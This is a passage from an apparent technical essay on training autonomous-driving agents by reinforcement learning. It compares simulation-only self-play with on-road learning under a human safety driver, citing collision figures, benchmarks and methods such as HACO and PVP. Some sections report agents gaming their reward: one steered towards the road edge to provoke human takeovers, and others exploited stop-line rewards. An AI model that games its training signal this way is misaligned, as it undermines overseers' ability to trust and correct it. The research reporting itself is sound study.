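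If an agent that started from random steering drove at 30 miles per hour and crashed twice an hour, as the self-play agents did even after training, it would have about 3,300 crashes in its first 50,000 miles unless the safety driver prevented them. US drivers average 0.17 police-reported crashes over that distance. Companies have to report collisions, system failures and hard braking, and the California DMV can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives.

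In most other countries, vehicle rules draw on United Nations agreements. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles among the vehicles covered by the regulation, UN Regulation No. 185. The European Union takes part in these votes, and a Council of the EU document lists the regulation among the proposals for the June session.

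This regulation covers vehicle approval, so it sets the standard for a finished product and does not authorise experiments. The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A companion proposal for a UN Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists the evidence needed: simulation, track tests and road tests, a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and monitoring once the vehicle is in service. An agent in early training could not be approved because it can't yet drive.

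A competent system that keeps learning in service is a harder case. The transport partnership ERTICO reports in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* that the new framework emphasises software updates and continuous monitoring, among other things, so regulators evidently expect the software to change. But if a car changed its policy after every trip, its approval tests would soon apply to a policy it no longer used. It would be easier to satisfy the rules by collecting data from the fleet, retraining the policy elsewhere and testing each new version before release.

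It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will interpret the rules on this point. The official guidance on interpretation was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives mid-September as the date for a revised version.

### Learner drivers

The best counter-argument is that society already lets unskilled learners drive on public roads without asking pedestrians for permission. Inexperienced drivers are still a danger after they pass the driving test. Based on NHTSA's figures, about 5,200 people died in 2024 in US crashes that involved a driver aged 15 to 20. Many of those drivers would have had a licence, and some were not at fault, but the number gives an idea of how many deaths a country will accept so that new drivers can gain experience.

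Much of the comparison with learner drivers holds. A learner has a supervisor, as a test vehicle has a safety driver, and both gain freedom in stages. In one respect, the agent has a stronger case for learning on real roads. Each person has to learn separately, but a developer can copy one trained policy into thousands of cars, so a single risky training period could serve them all.

A million steps at ten per second is about 28 hours of driving, which would not be unusual for a human learner, so the amount of practice doesn't explain the difference either. In that time the SAC agent accumulated an average safety cost of 7,940, whereas even ten collisions by a human learner would alarm an instructor.

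The comparison with a human learner fails because the learner already knows a lot before the first lesson. A person of 16 or 17 has spent years watching how people and vehicles move, knows without trying it that driving into a wall is dangerous, and wants to avoid injury. Most learners slow down when they are unsure, and they understand an instruction to brake. An untrained agent has none of this, and exploration makes it experiment where a learner would slow down. The agent is also harder to supervise. An instructor can often see a learner's mistake coming, but a random swerve gives no warning, and safety drivers sometimes stop paying attention.

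The learner-driver argument therefore supports letting a supervised agent practise in traffic once it can hold its lane, brake for people and leave the supervisor time to react, but not starting there with an untrained policy. Licensing authorities can assume a teenager has most of these basic skills, but they would have to test an agent for them before its first drive.

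## First view: let the agent crash only in simulation

An agent could do all its crashing in a simulator and learn basic skills there before its first drive on a real road. Its developers would then switch learning off and put only the finished policy on the road. Supporters of this approach see no need to limit collisions during training, because the agent learns from them. Mitchell, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Vehicle Mixed Reality Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Multi-Lane Driving*, call collisions and near-collisions essential to learning, but they worry about running an immature policy on real vehicles. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, reject trial and error on real roads because of its "prohibitive safety risks" and its cost.

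A simulator can also produce dangerous situations on demand and in any quantity. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) observe in *TerraZero* that recorded driving consists mostly of steady lane-following and routine stops. Near misses with pedestrians and turns across oncoming traffic are rare in the recordings. Simulation is also very cheap. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, put the cost of their simulated driving at less than $5 per million kilometres on rented computers.

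### Self-play, step by step

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built GIGAFLOW, a simulator for self-play on a very large scale. One policy controls all the moving traffic, including pedestrians and cyclists.

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds at once. Each world uses one of eight synthetic maps, randomly stretched, skewed or flipped, and has up to 150 road users in random positions. The simulator gives each road user a destination and up to three waypoints. It also draws a size, from roughly a pedestrian to a seven-metre vehicle, and a set of reward weights. One agent may lose a lot of reward for a collision or for running a red light and another very little, so the traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the flow.

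Every 0.3 seconds, each agent receives a description of the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users. It doesn't receive their destinations or reward weights, so it has to allow for them behaving unexpectedly. A single neural network with six million parameters then picks one of twelve actions for each agent. Each action combines a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

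The simulator moves all the agents forward and checks whether any of their outlines touch. Agents earn reward for reaching a waypoint or destination. Collisions, leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red and harsh braking reduce the reward, and high-speed collisions reduce it more. PPO then updates the shared network using the experience of all the agents, so they all drive slightly better in the next round. Wu and colleagues describe self-play as an automatic curriculum because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

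Late in training, most steps are uneventful and do almost nothing to improve the network. GIGAFLOW therefore compares the outcome of each action with a second network's prediction and drops the steps where the two nearly match, which can be up to 80% of all steps. An unexpected collision differs sharply from the prediction, so GIGAFLOW keeps that step.

Even so, the agents need an enormous amount of practice. In one test, cars spread over several motorway lanes had to merge into one lane to get past an obstruction. After 100 million steps, nearly a year of non-stop driving at 0.3 seconds a step, the agents still left their lanes and crashed. After five billion steps, some could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, all of them got through reliably.

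The full run lasted more than a trillion steps and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times the driverless distance that Waymo reports for its whole fleet. It took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate, the driving cost less than $8,000.

### How the finished policy drives

When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the trained agents in GIGAFLOW itself, the agents drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. That is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States.

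That comparison makes the agents look safer in several ways. The researchers had set every road user to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances they used in training and let the agents make decisions more often. Each agent also shared the road only with copies of itself. But the simulator counts light touches as collisions, even those that would never appear in a police report.

The benchmark tests are a better guide, because the policy drove in simulators it had never trained in, among road users that other people had programmed. It beat the previous best results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The nuPlan and Waymax tests use short scenes based on recordings of real traffic.

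In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other road users who broke traffic-light rules. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five of them. They developed the agent, so they are not neutral judges, but they published videos of every infraction.

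If the Waymax scenes last about eight seconds each, the test covers some 98 hours of driving. The agent therefore collides about every half hour and has an avoidable, at-fault collision about every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years in GIGAFLOW. Much of the difference comes from faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with two road users overlapping and cars that swerve into the agent. But real drivers also make strange moves, and a policy's collision rate evidently depends heavily on how other road users behave.

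These figures all come from tests of a finished policy, and the agents must have crashed far more times during training. If they had averaged one collision per 1,000 kilometres over the whole run, for example, they would have crashed 1.6 million times. Supporters of simulation-only training don't consider this a problem, because simulated crashes don't hurt anyone.

### Later self-play systems

The self-play agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on Waymo's recorded scenes also did well in tests. In 10,000 scenes they had not trained on, an average of 99.81% of the agents in each scene reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% touched or crossed the road edge. In training scenes, 0.38% collided. The small difference in collisions suggests that the agents had learned to drive rather than just memorising particular streets.

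Cornelisse and colleagues wanted reliable simulated traffic for testing other driving systems, and their self-play agents are a clear improvement by that standard. The two best entries in Waymo's 2024 contest for simulated traffic, which learned from human driving, had collisions in 5% to 6% of scenes. But those entries were meant to reproduce human movements, while the self-play agents only had to reach a given point safely and were tested among copies of themselves.

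TerraZero, a simulator from the software company Applied Intuition, addresses what Wu and colleagues see as the main weaknesses of GIGAFLOW. They object that GIGAFLOW's maps are all variants of a few synthetic ones, and that its scenes leave out roadworks, clusters of crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. TerraZero takes its maps mainly from real cities and includes all of these hazards. It also varies the traffic signals, vehicle sizes, vehicle handling and reward weights between episodes, so one map can yield a practically unlimited number of training scenes.

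The policies learn by RL alone, without any human driving to copy. Wu and colleagues report that, in simulation, one policy scored highest on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions. They believe it is the first fully learned policy to do so. The policies also learned in simulation to drive on the left without specific instruction, which suggests that they can pick up local conventions from the layout of the road.

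*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, keeps the trial and error but makes self-play optional. Its driving policy, DriveRL, starts from random settings and trains in 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Each world starts from a recorded scene, and the other road users either follow simple rules or repeat what they did in the recording. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. On the standard nuPlan test with cars that react to the agent, DriveRL scored 94.25 out of 100, compared with 93.80 for GIGAFLOW.

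Adding self-play improved DriveRL's nuPlan results only slightly. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, where the other cars follow simple rules, so its scores don't reward the ability to cope with more natural drivers. They still chose self-play for the version they put on real roads.

These benchmark scores measure more than safety. On another benchmark, NAVSIM, a camera-only version of the Xiaomi system scored 95.3, above the recorded human driver's 94.8. The system scored higher overall because it made faster progress along the route, even though it scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and the human scored a perfect 100.

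### Rebuilding real streets

GIGAFLOW and TerraZero represent the world to the agent as a list of positions and speeds. A car that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can produce them, and video-game graphics differ visibly from real streets. Gao and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the chip company Horizon Robotics instead rebuilt real streets from recordings. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. A computer fits the blobs to the camera images and can then quickly draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied.

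The driving system RAD learns in three stages. It first learns to recognise lanes, vehicles and other features of the road. It then learns to imitate expert drivers, so it doesn't begin its trial and error with random steering. In the last stage, it practises in reconstructions of recorded clips, which the researchers chose for their risky, dense traffic. It receives a penalty when it hits a vehicle or a fixed object, or strays too far from the expert's path or heading. Reinforcement learning updates alternate with further imitation, which keeps the driving smooth and humanlike.

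In tests on reconstructed streets that it had not trained on, RAD's collision rate was a third that of systems trained by imitation alone. This is again a test result, so it doesn't show how often RAD crashed while learning. But it suggests that a policy learns something from practising dangerous situations that it doesn't learn from copying good drivers. Expert drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

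The reconstructions also have limits. An episode ends as soon as the car collides or strays too far, partly because the images become unreliable after that. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. If the agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. If it cuts in front of another driver, that driver won't honk, brake or refuse to give way. RAD can therefore learn what a dangerous situation looks like, but not how other people would respond to its behaviour.

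### A real car among virtual ones

Mitchell and colleagues combined a real vehicle with virtual obstacles. A DeepRacer, a model car at one-eighteenth scale, drove around a three-lane track with a lap of about 16 metres. The other cars, twelve moving and four stationary, existed only in a simulator. Motion-capture cameras tracked the model car and sent its position to the simulator, which penalised the agent when the car got too close to a virtual one and recorded a collision when their outlines overlapped. The agent could learn from crashes without damaging anything, while still dealing with real motors, tyres and delays. It decided only when to change lane or speed, and a conventional controller steered the car.

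The agent had first trained only in simulation. When it took over the real car, it hit nearly every obstacle. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the real car responded more slowly than the simulated one, which left the agent too little time to stop or swerve. After further training in mixed reality, the collisions almost disappeared. In the training run they plotted, though, the collision rate rose again at around 20,000 and 30,000 steps before it began to fall more steadily. The trained agent also drove so cautiously that virtual traffic sometimes queued behind it.

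Mixed-reality training departs from the strict form of this view because the agent keeps learning in a real vehicle. A full-size car would need an empty track, since it could still hit a real wall or person. The method corrects errors in how the simulator models the vehicle, but not in how it models other drivers, who are still simulated. The experiment is still useful because it compares the same agent on the same real vehicle before and after practice with real hardware.

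### The gap between simulator and road

The model car's first drives illustrate the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation drives a real vehicle. This gap is the main objection to crashing only in simulation. A policy learns to avoid the crashes its simulator can produce, but every simulator gets some of the physics, sensor readings and human behavior wrong.

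The physics is the easiest part of a simulator to improve. GIGAFLOW moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians with a bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and in its basic form ignores skidding. TerraZero has separate models for different road users and adds tyre forces for trucks. *SHRED* (2026), a newer self-play system, also gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics. A slightly wrong braking distance can turn a near miss into a collision, but engineers can measure braking distances on a track and correct the simulator.

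Sensors cause more trouble because a GIGAFLOW agent receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly, while a real car has to work them out from cameras or other sensors that sometimes miss things. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely leaves out perception.

Many developers now deal with this by training two policies. A teacher learns by trial and error from exact positions, and a student then learns to drive similarly from camera images. The student in *DriveZero* learns from recorded images and never enters a simulator during training, so it cannot learn from its own collisions. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the student drives in a simple rendered world while the teacher corrects it, and afterwards adapts to real images. This student reached a given driving score in about one three-thousandth of the steps that direct RL from images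 needed. *Pictura* (2026) instead uses direct RL, training a policy by self-play for 50 billion steps using only rendered camera views.

Other people's behaviour is the hardest part of driving to simulate. An agent trained by self-play meets only copies of itself, so it can come to depend on habits the copies share, such as who gives way at a narrow gap. According to *SPACeR* (2025), one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads is that they behave differently from humans.

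*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy them. The policies handled junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane. But they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A policy that relies on others in this way could look safe among copies of itself and then crash when it meets a driver who expects it to give way.

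*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports tests of self-play policies in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how cars follow one another. Policies trained on 10 maps had a collision rate of 46.6%. With 50,000 maps, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the policy was at fault in half of those collisions. Even the lower rate is far above the 0.44% that Cornelisse and colleagues measured among copies of one policy, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

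For policies trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving demonstrations cut the collision rate from 34.6% to 22.4%. Adding three hours cut it only to 25.5%. Variety in the training maps reduced collisions much more than either amount of demonstrations.

### Randomised training and unfamiliar tests

Supporters of simulation-only training reply that the simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly if it varies enough. GIGAFLOW varies how strongly each vehicle responds to throttle and steering commands, from 80% to 125% of normal. It also adds noise to what the agents observe and gives each traffic light random timings. If a real car falls within those ranges, the policy has already driven something like it. DriveRL used the same idea to prepare for real roads, mixing the flawed output of real onboard sensors into its training.

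Randomisation works best for errors that engineers can express as a range, such as a sluggish throttle. It is much harder to write down a range that covers a child chasing a ball, a police officer waving traffic through a red light and a driver who flashes his headlights to mean "go ahead". Randomly varying everything else in the simulation won't add anything the designers left out.

Tests in unfamiliar simulators can reveal some of these omissions before a policy reaches the road. GIGAFLOW's benchmark results are good evidence that its policy doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. Two of its three benchmarks also include errors from real sensor data, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. But different simulators can share a mistake. In nuPlan and Waymax, most of the other cars follow some version of the Intelligent Driver Model, so passing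 both tests is weak evidence that a policy can handle drivers who behave differently.

Results are weaker when the unfamiliar test uses camera images. In HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds streets from real recordings, the Xiaomi system had the best result in the comparison but completed only 54.5% of its routes on average.

There is much less published evidence from real vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation and say that claims about real-world performance will have to wait until someone transfers such policies to physical cars. According to *DriveZero*, Xiaomi has since put DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it driving in dense traffic on a city road. This shows that a policy trained from scratch by simulated trial and error can drive a full-size car among real people. But the description of the trial doesn't give the distance driven or the number of collisions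 or takeovers, so readers can't calculate how safe the policy was. A policy could also perform well in a single demonstration and still crash many times as often as a human driver.

### Where companies do their trial and error

The companies behind these systems all do their trial and error off the road. Xiaomi trains DriveRL in simulated worlds built from its own driving logs and uses real traffic to validate the result. Horizon Robotics researchers helped develop RAD's reconstructed streets. Applied Intuition has TerraZero, and *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes how a policy trained in TerraZero can become the teacher for one that drives from camera images.

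NVIDIA supplies simulation tools to other developers, including AlpaSim, an open-source simulator it promotes for testing and refining driving policies. A company announcement reprinted by the trade magazine Pipeline also mentions AlpaGym, which is for closed-loop RL, where the simulated world responds to what the agent does. These sources are research papers and marketing material, so they show where companies develop their RL methods but not how much of the driving in a car on sale comes from RL.

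A car that stops learning before it reaches the road can't adapt on the spot to something its simulator never contained. It may make the same mistake every time until its developers record the situation, add it to the simulator, retrain the policy and release a new version. Every other car with the same policy is likely to make that mistake too. A car that kept learning on the road might correct the mistake sooner, but it would have to experiment around other people.

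## Second view: let it learn on the road with a human ready to take over

A driving agent needs a signal that it has made a mistake, and a human can provide one without a collision. A person in the driving seat can take control just before the car would crash, and the learning algorithm can count the takeover as a failure. The car can then learn where it will actually drive, among real people and with its own brakes and sensors, so nobody has to build an accurate simulator first. Supporters of this approach expect the agent to make dangerous mistakes, and they rely on the human to cut each one short. The human has to react in time to every mistake, including those in the first minutes, when the car steers more or less at random.

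### Early experiments with real cars

In *Learning to Drive a Real Car in 20 Minutes* (Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp, 2007), a car learned on board to follow a path of GPS positions in an area without obstacles, according to *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018). The reward depended on how far the car was from the path, so the agent got frequent feedback without hitting anything. This worked because the designers knew in advance where the car should be. On an ordinary road, the right position also depends on what other road users are doing.

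Kendall and colleagues, at the British company Wayve, used takeovers instead. They trained a modified Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car weighing 500 kg, to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent received images from a single roof camera and the car's speed and steering angle, then chose a new steering angle and a target speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the car went faster than 10 km/h.

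The reward was the car's forward speed, so its total over an episode was the distance driven. A takeover stopped the reward but added no penalty, and the agent could increase its total reward only by driving well enough that the human did not take over.

The learning algorithm used two neural networks. One estimated the return from each action, as in Q-learning, and the other learned to choose the steering and speed with the highest estimated return. Both started from random weights. But the researchers had already used a simulator to choose the learning rate, the amount of exploration and other training settings, so some of the trial and error had taken place off the road.

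In each training episode, the car drove with random noise added to its actions until it left the lane and could not recover. The driver then took over and steered it back to the centre in about 10 seconds, while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks. In test episodes, the car drove without the noise. The researchers stopped training when the test results no longer improved.

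| Driver | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in test | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| RL from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| RL from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

The best version used a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each camera image into a short list of numbers. The autoencoder learned by trying to reconstruct the images from those numbers, beginning with images from five episodes of random driving. It could learn from every image without waiting for a takeover, which left the driving policy with less to learn. This version's 11 episodes covered less distance in total than the length of the road. Even at half the speed limit, driving that far would take under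 three minutes, so most of the 15 minutes must have gone on resets and updates.

The experiment shows that RL can teach a real car a simple task after about a dozen failures, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. A 250-metre drive without a takeover is too short to show whether a policy fails every kilometre or every thousand kilometres, and the paper reports only the best performance of each version.

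The safety driver also had an unusually easy job. At 10 km/h, a car taking random actions needed 2.6 seconds to cover the 7.35 metres between takeovers. At 50 km/h, it would cover that distance in about half a second, which is less time than most people need to react. The driver could also let the car leave its lane before stepping in because the road was private, but doing so on a busy two-way road might put the car in front of a lorry.

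When other drivers wanted to use the road, the researchers ended the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. This was reasonable, since the agent hadn't caused the interruption, but it meant the agent learned nothing from meeting other cars.

Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the agent improves. An agent that needs a takeover every 10 metres has 100 failures per kilometre to learn from, but one that needs a takeover every 1,000 kilometres has almost none. If each of those rare takeovers prevented a crash, the agent would still be far from safe enough to drive alone. They also warn that an agent with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across oncoming traffic in the UK.

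### Learning from the human's correction

A driver who takes over also demonstrates what the car should have done. Wayve's method didn't use this information, but later methods learn mainly from it. HG-DAgger, one of the methods in the MetaDrive comparison, trains the agent to copy the human's actions during takeovers and discards the agent's own driving. IWR gives takeovers extra weight in training. Neither method directly teaches the agent to avoid the actions the human overrode.

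*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, a method that uses human takeovers to train a driving agent. During a takeover, the system records both the human's action, which the car carries out, and the action the agent would have taken. HACO raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the agent's. The researchers call these estimates proxy values because they stand in for the returns that a reward function would normally provide. The agent receives no reward, so nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash or a jerky turn.

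This gives the agent an incentive to cause takeovers, because situations in which the human drives well now have high proxy values. When Li, Peng and Zhou removed the part of HACO that discourages takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. During training, this made the human take over and produced more highly rated driving. In the final test, with no human to take over, the car left the road every time.

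HACO therefore charges the agent a cost when a takeover begins. At first sight, a fixed cost of 1 would do, but people react late. By the time the human grabs the wheel, the agent may already be braking correctly, and a fixed cost would punish it for that. When the researchers tried a fixed cost, the trained agent stayed at its starting point and never moved. They instead made the cost depend on how far the agent's action differed from the human's:

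$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Here $a_n$ is the agent's combination of steering and acceleration and $a_h$ is the human's. The cost is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions, so a late takeover adds almost no cost if the agent is already doing the right thing. With this cost, the agent completed 83% of its test drives.

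Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a simpler method called PVP, which they first presented in 2023. It gives the human's action a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1. For each moment of a takeover, training reduces the error

$$(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2$$

where Q is again the network's estimate for an action in situation s. On its own, this would teach the agent only about the moments when a human stepped in. PVP spreads the values to the rest of the drive with the temporal-difference update from ordinary Q-learning, but without a reward term:

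$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If γ is 0.99 and the human's action at a bend has a value of 1, the update pulls the value of the action just before it towards 0.99 and the value of an action ten steps earlier towards about 0.90. The agent comes to prefer actions that lead to places where it has learned what a good driver would do. Because the update uses the value of the best next action, in principle it spreads mainly the +1 to earlier actions. The −1 teaches the agent to avoid one action in one situation and, because a neural network generalizes, in similar ones. When Peng and colleagues turned off the spreading of values to earlier actions, the agent's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%, though they ran that version only once.

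The researchers could not give the overridden action an ordinary reward of −1, because the usual update requires the result of an action and the car never carried that one out. Letting the car try it might be dangerous. They could therefore reward only the human's actions, with +1, and an agent trained in this way learned to misbehave so that the human would keep driving.

PVP treats any driving the human doesn't interrupt as acceptable. This gives it far more data than the takeovers alone, but it makes the human's judgement the only definition of safety. If the car passes within 30 centimetres of a cyclist and the driver doesn't step in, the agent learns that this distance is acceptable.

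Takeovers also become a smaller share of the data as the agent improves. Peng and colleagues found that some agents forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, although the human had demonstrated it several times, because the demonstrations were only a few seconds among hours of other driving. They now draw half of every training batch from takeovers. The agent therefore keeps practising on old corrections, which partly answers the concern about a weakening signal, but it still has no corrections for dangers that haven't come up yet.

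### Collisions under a human guardian

Li, Peng and Zhou ran their main experiments in a simulator to avoid risk to the human participants, so their results show how many collisions a guardian fails to prevent. HACO and PVP trained on similar MetaDrive courses. The human supervised HACO with a steering wheel and PVP with a keyboard. SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, learned without a human.

| Driver | Training steps | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Test drives completed |
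|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Human alone, PVP study | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |

As in the earlier MetaDrive comparison, the gap in collision rates is much smaller than the gap in totals. SAC had about 90 times as many collisions as HACO, but less than three times the collision rate, and PVP's rate was slightly higher than TD3's. So the totals are lower mostly because training was much shorter, since an agent learns faster from corrections than from crashes. The solo agents' rates again include their better driving late in training, so comparing them probably understates how much the guardian helped at the start.

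The human also collided 39 times when driving alone, and a guardian can't be expected to keep an agent's collision rate far below their own. The same guardian might do much better in ordinary traffic. Still, HACO had 30 collisions in a 50-minute session while supervised by an alert person who had nothing else to do.

Results can depend heavily on the person, the controls or the details of the software. When Peng and colleagues reran HACO with a keyboard, it had 130 collisions in 40,000 steps and completed only 14% of its test drives, compared with 83% originally. That was a single run, but the gap is too large to put much trust in any single figure for HACO.

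### A car that learned on campus roads

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Li and colleagues at Tianjin University, who used their method H-DSAC to train a full driving policy on a real vehicle. H-DSAC applies PVP's +1 and −1 labels to DSAC's range of estimated returns, but the policy still chooses actions by their average value. Each update divides the error by the square of the range's spread, so an error of the same size changes an uncertain estimate less than a more certain one.

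The vehicle drove on campus roads used by pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. It had lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), cameras and radar. Software turned the detected obstacles into 240 distance readings around the vehicle, so the agent didn't have to learn to recognise a pedestrian. The agent also received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, the next 30 points on the route, and instructions such as "turn left". It chose steering and acceleration ten times a second.

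The policy started with random settings and trained without episodes or a reward. The vehicle drove continuously along one route for 100,000 steps while a driver watched. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The paper gives the training time as about two hours, but 100,000 steps at ten per second take nearly 2.8 hours.

During the first 10,000 steps, or roughly 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. Over the next 30,000 steps, the driver took over less often and the vehicle learned to drive straight, although its speed still varied noticeably. At around 50,000 steps, the researchers introduced harder scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. The takeover rate jumped, but it had fallen again by 60,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, after about two and a quarter hours, the vehicle completed the route without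 a takeover.

In the tests that followed, the vehicle stopped for a crossing pedestrian and steered around another during a left turn. On a second route, where it had not trained, it passed a stationary car and got through a junction with heavy traffic. This is a clear advance on Wayve's work on an empty road, and it shows that an agent can go from random steering to driving among people in an afternoon.

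The spike at 50,000 steps suggests that the agent had met few people before then. According to the paper, the campus naturally included random pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles, but these were also among the harder scenes introduced halfway through. If the driver spent the most erratic period on fairly empty roads, that was a sensible precaution, but it would also mean that we can learn little from the experiment about starting with a random policy in traffic.

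Li and colleagues conclude that their method can learn on real roads with "low safety costs", but the only safety costs they report come from simulation. For the real vehicle, they plot the takeover rate over time and give no count of takeovers, collisions or near misses. A takeover to correct a wobble looks the same on that plot as one that stops the vehicle a metre from a cyclist. The lidar was measuring distances, so the researchers could in principle have recorded how close the vehicle came to people and how much time was left at each takeover. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the driver was comfortably in control each time or sometimes lucky.

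### Agents that request help

The methods so far leave it to the human to notice danger. In Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, the agent hands over control itself. Their system, SAGE, is meant for agents that can already drive and then meet something new. It uses several neural networks that predict what will happen over the next few steps if the agent carries out its plan. From these predictions it calculates a number that the researchers call fear:

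$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted probability of a collision or other safety violation, $\hat{\sigma}$ measures how uncertain the predictions are, and β sets the balance between them. The agent hands over control when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when recent predictions were wrong, so the agent requests help sooner in unfamiliar places. The expert then keeps control for a short time so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. Afterwards, the agent imitates the expert most strongly where it estimates the expert's action was much better than its own.

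In one simulated experiment, the agent trained on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another with different roads and unfamiliar vehicles such as fire engines. Fear and handovers rose sharply after the switch, then declined as the agent adapted. Two comparison agents, which could not request help, collided more after the switch and recovered more slowly.

The researchers also built test scenes from Waymo's recordings and made some of them harder by having other cars cut in. After training, SAGE collided in 13.2% of the hard scenes, a large improvement on SAC's 43.8% in simulation. It also collided in 8.8% of the normal scenes, and both rates are far too high for a real road.

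None of these simulated experiments tests whether a person could respond to such a request in time. The expert was always another trained policy, which can take control instantly and can't be distracted. In the tests with real hardware, a small robot drove indoors at less than 2 km/h and reached its goal in all 80 attempts. In one of those tests, the expert stopped abruptly when an obstacle crossed its path. After several rounds of training, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead of copying the expert's abrupt stop.

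An agent can request help only for dangers it predicts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, and that handovers may then come late. Peng and colleagues object more generally that methods of this kind put people at risk because the human doesn't have full control. The objection is strong if the human steps in only on request. It is much weaker if the human can also take over at any time, but then someone has to watch the road constantly anyway.

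### The supervisor's workload

The human steered in 27% of HACO's training steps and 37% of PVP's, but had to watch all of them. Li, Peng and Zhou gave their participants at least three hours of rest after each session of nearly an hour. On that schedule, training one car around the clock would take at least four people. These experiments needed only a modest amount of supervision because training was short. An agent that had to wait weeks for a rare situation to come up would need far more.

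Taking over less often doesn't seem a good way to save effort. In a variant of HACO, the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time. The agent then completed only 40% of its test drives, about half as many as with frequent, short takeovers.

Making the agent more predictable helps more. Supervisors told Peng and colleagues that random actions exhausted them, because the car jittered and could suddenly head for the side of the road. PVP therefore adds no randomness to the agent's actions. In CARLA, an otherwise identical version with random actions needed nearly twice as much human driving and completed only 20% of its test drives, compared with 73% for PVP. PVP's agent still explores in a sense, because an untrained policy makes many mistakes even without added randomness, but they are consistent enough for a person to anticipate. In a small user study, participants rated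 PVP 4.7 out of 5 and HACO 2.3, with higher scores meaning less stress.

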